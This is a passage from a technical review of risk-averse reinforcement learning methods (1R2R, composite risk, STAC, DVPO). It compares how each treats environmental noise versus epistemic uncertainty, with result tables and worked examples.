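| 1 | 5 | 7.07 | 3.62 | −0.64 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 5.59 | 3.91 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 5.02 | 4.02 | 0.99 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 5 | 4.03 | 1.01 |

The agent switches to the noisy lever after 20 records at α = 0.9, but never switches at α = 0.5. The scores differ from the lever's true CVaR, which is 4.44 at α = 0.9 and 0 at α = 0.5, because a bell curve poorly describes payouts that are always 0 or 10. Rigter and colleagues acknowledge that their models don't suit outcomes that fall into separate groups.

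Adding the variances also obscures how little the agent knows about noisy actions. After four records, the standard error of 2.5 raises the combined standard deviation by only 0.59. For an action without noise, the same standard error would raise it by the full 2.5. A risk-neutral offline agent needs the same protection against that standard error in both cases.

### What 1R2R gained and lost

Rigter and colleagues tuned every method for average return on the 12 standard D4RL datasets. 1R2R was competitive with the strongest risk-neutral methods, but training diverged on several datasets without the risk-averse sampling. The best α was 0.9 on nine of the 12 datasets, so a mild penalty was usually enough. Because the simulated robots in these datasets are deterministic, the results support being cautious about model errors but don't support avoiding noise.

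Two tasks with random dynamics test that case more directly. In the first, the agent must exchange 100 units of one currency for another before a deadline while the exchange rate fluctuates. Waiting for a better rate earns more on average, but sometimes the rate gets worse instead. In the second, the agent chooses drug doses for a simulated HIV patient, and the drugs' effectiveness varies at random. Rigter and colleagues tuned all methods for average performance in the worst 10% of runs. CODAC is an earlier risk-averse method that learns return distributions.

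| Method | Currency, worst 10% | Currency, average | HIV, worst 10% | HIV, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1R2R | 64.0 | 78.8 | 53.9 | 73.5 |
| 1R2R without risk-averse sampling | 31.4 | 99.7 | 41.2 | 56.7 |
| 1R2R with a single model | 61.3 | 80.1 | 47.3 | 64.3 |
| CODAC | 67.6 | 74.0 | 26.7 | 59.9 |
| MOPO | 55.0 | 64.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In the currency task, risk-averse sampling doubled the worst-case score but lowered average return by 21 points. A trader who must avoid a bad result may accept that, but it is a large loss for an agent meant to maximise its average return. The version with a single model, which has no disagreement between models to penalise, scored almost the same, so nearly all of the effect came from avoiding noise.

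MOPO's currency results fit the earlier concern about its penalty, which is the largest standard deviation that any of its models predicts. MOPO did better than most other risk-neutral methods in the worst 10% of runs but worse than most on average. The evidence is weak because MOPO's average varied by about 22 points between training runs and the researchers had tuned it to perform well in bad outcomes.

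In the HIV task, risk-averse sampling improved both scores. Training without it was unstable in some runs, so part of the gain probably came from avoiding model errors. Rigter and colleagues also tested the Hopper and Walker2D robots while random forces pushed them. Across the 12 datasets for these robots, risk-averse sampling raised the average return on eight, lowered it on one, and prevented training from diverging on three. A combined penalty can therefore increase average return in a random environment if the agent gains more from avoiding model errors than it loses by passing up opportunities.

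1R2R's training method also adds caution because it applies CVaR at every imagined step, whereas the researchers judged it by total reward per episode. Suppose a route has 100 steps with equal, independent, normally distributed noise, and its total reward has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 5. At α = 0.9, applying CVaR to the total subtracts 0.98. Applying it to each step subtracts 0.0975 a hundred times, or 9.75. Rigter and colleagues recognise that this per-step approach, called dynamic risk, can be overly conservative, but they prefer it for offline learning because it discourages the agent from leaving the data at any step.

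### Separate attitudes to noise and ignorance

Rigter and colleagues suggest that future work use composite risk, which lets a designer set an agent's caution about noise and about ignorance separately. As defined in *SENTINEL* (Eriksson, Basu and colleagues, 2021), composite risk first applies one risk measure to the returns in each environment that the agent considers plausible, which sets the attitude to noise. It then applies another risk measure to the resulting scores, which sets the attitude to ignorance.

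Suppose an agent has pulled the noisy lever about ten times, and four critics estimate the chance that it pays 10 at 30%, 40%, 60% and 70%. Their value estimates are 3, 4, 6 and 7. If each critic averages only the worst half of payouts, their scores are 0, 0, 2 and 4. The agent can then average all four scores or only the lowest two.

| Attitude to noise | Attitude to ignorance | Score after about ten pulls | Score with unlimited data |
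|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | 5 | 5 |
| Neutral | Worst half | 3.5 | 5 |
| Worst half | Neutral | 1.5 | 0 |
| Worst half | Worst half | 0 | 0 |

The second row describes an agent that is cautious at first but eventually chooses the noisy lever. This suits an offline agent that should maximise average return. The method in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* aims for the same behaviour by being pessimistic only about the estimated values. UA-DQN, the agent from the windy ledge, also treats the two uncertainties separately.

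Eriksson and colleagues prove that combining two coherent risk measures gives another coherent one. Coherent measures satisfy certain consistency rules, for example that an option which always pays at least as much as another can't get a worse score. CVaR is coherent, but scoring an option by its mean minus its standard deviation can break this rule. A lever that pays 10 one time in ten and 0 otherwise has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3, so it scores −2, while a lever that always pays 0 scores 0.

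Their algorithm trains four C51 critics, each on a random third of the data. The earlier formula for random masks implies that the critics' disagreement after long training should be about 1.4 times the standard error, so it should shrink at the right rate. The algorithm also weights the critics to reduce the influence of those that differ most from the rest. This may remove bad estimates, but it can also remove disagreement that is evidence of epistemic uncertainty.

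They tested it on a simulated five-lane highway with ten other cars. The reward favours speed and good lane use, and a crash ends the episode. The table gives averages over 20 training runs.

| Agent | Average return | Average of the worst 25% | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single C51 critic, risk-neutral | 26.0 | 19.5 | 840 |
| Four critics, risk-neutral | 26.6 | 20.9 | 617 |
| Four critics, averse to noise only | 26.8 | 21.5 | 646 |
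| Four critics, averse to both | 27.4 | 24.2 | 341 |
| UA-DQN | 24.5 | 16.9 | 1,061 |

Making the four-critic agent averse to noise alone had no clear effect, but making it averse to ignorance as well roughly halved the crashes and slightly raised the average return. The comparison doesn't include an agent averse only to ignorance, so it's unclear whether the aversion to noise contributed anything.

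Löhr and colleagues show why a risk-averse agent also needs to account for epistemic uncertainty. In their offline driving task, a short route through three hazardous cells is better on average than a long detour, but about 27% of drives along it end in a crash. If the cells are equally dangerous, that is about 10% per cell. With five observations of each cell, the log has a 21% chance of containing no crashes. An agent that applies CVaR to the observed crash rates then estimates no crash risk and takes the short route.

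Their remedy is to consider every crash probability that fits the log reasonably well compared with the best estimate. If a cell has k observations and no crashes, and the agent accepts any probability whose likelihood is at least 5% of the best estimate's, the highest it accepts is 1 − 0.05^(1/k). That is 45% after five observations and 3% after a hundred. The agent then minimises CVaR under the worst of these probabilities, and it never crashed, however many observations it had. A third agent, which maximised average reward using the observed rates, always took the short route. That was correct for its goal, so the cautious agent's lack of crashes shows that it achieved a different goal.

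The method can also be neutral about noise. If the designer sets the CVaR level to 1, the agent maximises its average reward under the worst plausible probabilities. Suppose the noisy lever has paid 10 on 50 of 100 pulls and nothing on the rest, and the agent treats a payout probability as plausible if its likelihood is at least 61% of the best estimate's. The lowest plausible average is then 4.5, which is one standard error below 5. With this setting, Löhr and colleagues' rule works like a lower confidence bound, and its penalty on the lever shrinks towards zero as data accumulate.

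### Penalising noise to prevent overestimation

Özalp's STAC algorithm penalises noise for a different reason, to prevent overestimation. Its critic learns a one-step return distribution, which captures variation in the immediate reward and in the estimated average value of the next state. The distribution excludes randomness further ahead, so its standard deviation is zero in a corridor that leads to the noisy lever.

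The training target is

r + γ × [μ(s′, a′) − βσ(s′, a′) + entropy bonus],

where μ and σ are the critic's mean and standard deviation for the next state and action, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The entropy bonus encourages the policy to keep its actions varied. Ignoring that bonus, with β = 0.25 and γ = 0.9 the corridor's value is 0.9 × (5 − 1.25) = 3.4 instead of 4.5, so the penalty reaches the corridor even though the corridor itself has no noise.

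Özalp proves that the average overestimate in one update is at most

(γ / 2k) × average over next states of the largest σ² of any action,

where a smaller k means that the policy shifts more completely toward the actions with the highest estimates. A value of β of at least the largest σ/(2k) is enough to prevent overestimation. If the noisy lever is the next state's only action, with k = 1 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 11, and the sufficient β is 2.5, which would lower the lever's score to −7.5.

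There is no overestimate to correct here, and the bound is far too high because it treats a random draw from the critic's distribution as an estimate the policy could act on. An error in a lever's estimated value can lead the agent to choose it, but the agent can't see the payout before choosing. One-step noise therefore helps with this correction only to the extent that it predicts errors in the estimates. Özalp argues that it does predict them, because the policy keeps exploiting small errors in the critic, which makes the targets vary even in deterministic environments.

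Özalp tested the argument that penalising epistemic uncertainty harms exploration by comparing STAC with ESTAC, a version that takes the lower of two critics' predictions instead of subtracting a penalty for noise. STAC scored higher than ESTAC on eight of nine control tasks. On four tasks, it also had the best score of the four algorithms tested. STAC used one critic, and the other algorithms used two.

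The comparison is biased towards STAC, however, because Özalp chose its β and dropout rates separately for each task. The best β was zero on three of the nine tasks, including Swimmer, where STAC scored 125 and ESTAC 104, so the penalty can't explain that win. Exploration also doesn't always matter more than caution. On the simulated highway, aversion to epistemic uncertainty reduced crashes and raised returns even though the agent was still collecting data.

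Gao, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, also subtract a distributional critic's spread, but multiply it by a random number each time to preserve some exploration. They warn that too much pessimism can reverse the ranking of two actions, but their example doesn't show this. The two actions have true returns of 1 and 2, and score 1 and 1.6 after the estimation errors are added and the penalties are subtracted, so the better action still ranks higher. Its penalty is 0.5, and would have to exceed 1.1 to reverse the ranking.

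### Is STAC's risk aversion a benefit?

STAC's penalty makes the agent risk-averse, which could be useful, but the main experiments measure typical scores. The table shows how these scores change with β on five tasks, with the same dropout rate throughout. The first three tasks are random because the lander faces wind and turbulence and the two-legged walker crosses randomly generated ground.

| Task | β = 0 | β = 0.125 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.375 | β = 0.5 |
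|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 266 | 264 | 157 | 14 | −78 |
| BipedalWalker | 172 | 125 | 263 | 308 | 305 |
| BipedalWalker, harder version | 62 | 119 | 43 | 0 | −60 |
| Hopper | 1,132 | 1,309 | 2,643 | 3,318 | 3,364 |
| HalfCheetah | 14,490 | 12,300 | 13,385 | 11,042 | 7,603 |

On LunarLander, the strongest penalty lowered the score by more than 340 points. These figures average the middle half of the results, so the worst quarter at β = 0.5 must average −78 or less. The penalty would have improved bad outcomes only if the worst quarter at β = 0 averaged even less, and Özalp doesn't report those results. Where a high β did badly, the critic's values were also too low, which suggests an error in estimating average returns more than a successful trade of return for safety.

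The penalty helped on the ordinary walking task and on Hopper but hurt on HalfCheetah. Hopper and HalfCheetah are both deterministic, so the amount of randomness in the environment doesn't by itself determine the best β. Özalp suggests that on simple tasks the critic's spread mostly reflects learning errors, which the penalty corrects. On harder tasks the spread may reflect the environment, and the penalty then slows learning.

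The trade-off is clearer in the navigation task where STAC took wider detours as β increased. The agent moves toward a corner of a square, and at each step it loses 0.1 plus an amount that depends on its distance from that corner. A circular danger zone lies in the middle of the square. Each step there risks a penalty of 10, with a probability that falls from 10% at the zone's centre to 0.2% at its edge.

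On a trip from the opposite corner, an agent that goes straight through loses about 1.9 to penalties on average, while one that goes all the way around loses about 3.7 to extra steps and distance. The detour is therefore worse by about 1.8 on average. But about 18% of straight trips incur at least one penalty, and the worst tenth lose about 11 on average. If the agent is judged by its worst tenth of trips, the detour is better by about 7.

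These are rough calculations from the task's rules, because Özalp shows the agents' routes but not their returns, and trained only one agent for each β. They agree with the task's design, in which the straight route is best for a risk-neutral agent and the detour for a risk-averse one. If the designer wants the highest average return, the wider detours are a drawback of STAC's method of preventing overestimation.

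### Noisy rewards in language-model training

Developers also use reinforcement learning to improve language models after their initial training. Each response receives a reward, often from another model. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a risk-averse version that maximises the average reward of the worst fraction of responses, so that very poor responses become less common.

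*DVPO* (Zhu, Xi and colleagues, 2025) addresses the different problem that the rewards themselves are often wrong. In its maths and science experiments, the training answers came from majority votes among five attempts by the model, so a correct response could receive a low reward. Because that low reward is a measurement error, avoiding such responses would make the model worse, even for a user who dislikes risk.

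DVPO's critic predicts a distribution of values at each token (a word or part of a word) by averaging three sets of 200 quantiles. The training loss penalises the critic if its lowest quantiles vary more than the target's, or if its highest quantiles vary less. This narrows the lower tail, where Zhu and colleagues want to suppress misleading low rewards, and preserves or widens the upper tail, where they want to keep signs of unusually good responses. Another term raises the predicted average when it is below the target's.

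DVPO's policy doesn't maximise CVaR. To decide which tokens to encourage, DVPO calculates how much better the result was than the critic expected for each quantile, then averages these differences. Because the calculation is linear, using only the critic's average values would give the same answer. The shape of the tails can therefore affect the policy only if training the critic on it changes those averages. Another term pulls the three sets of quantiles together, so their disagreement would be a poor measure of epistemic uncertainty.

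Zhu and colleagues compared DVPO with PPO, a standard algorithm whose critic predicts only average values, and with a pessimistic PPO that uses the lowest of several value estimates. All versions started from Qwen3-8B, an open language model. The maths and science rows give average accuracy on the same seven tests, and the dialogue row gives an average completion score over five subject areas.

| Training task | No reinforcement learning | PPO | Pessimistic PPO | DVPO |
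|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 34.6% | 34.7% | 36.0% | 39.7% |
| Science | 34.6% | 37.3% | 36.2% | 39.6% |
| Dialogue | 86.3% | 85.2% | no usable result | 86.8% |

The pessimistic version often produced long, incoherent responses on unfamiliar tasks and couldn't follow the format the dialogue test required. DVPO did best in all three rows, but on dialogue it gained only half a point over the untrained model. Three-quarters of its gain from maths training came from two small competition tests, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

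The researchers also added the parts of the loss one at a time during science training. Learning quantiles alone gave 36.6%, slightly below ordinary PPO. Making the sets of quantiles agree raised this to 38.0%, and matching the averages of the tails and correcting low predictions raised it to 38.7%. The terms that control the spread and curvature of the tails brought it to 39.6%. Much of the improvement therefore came from terms that treat the lower and upper tails the same way, and not from modelling the distribution alone.
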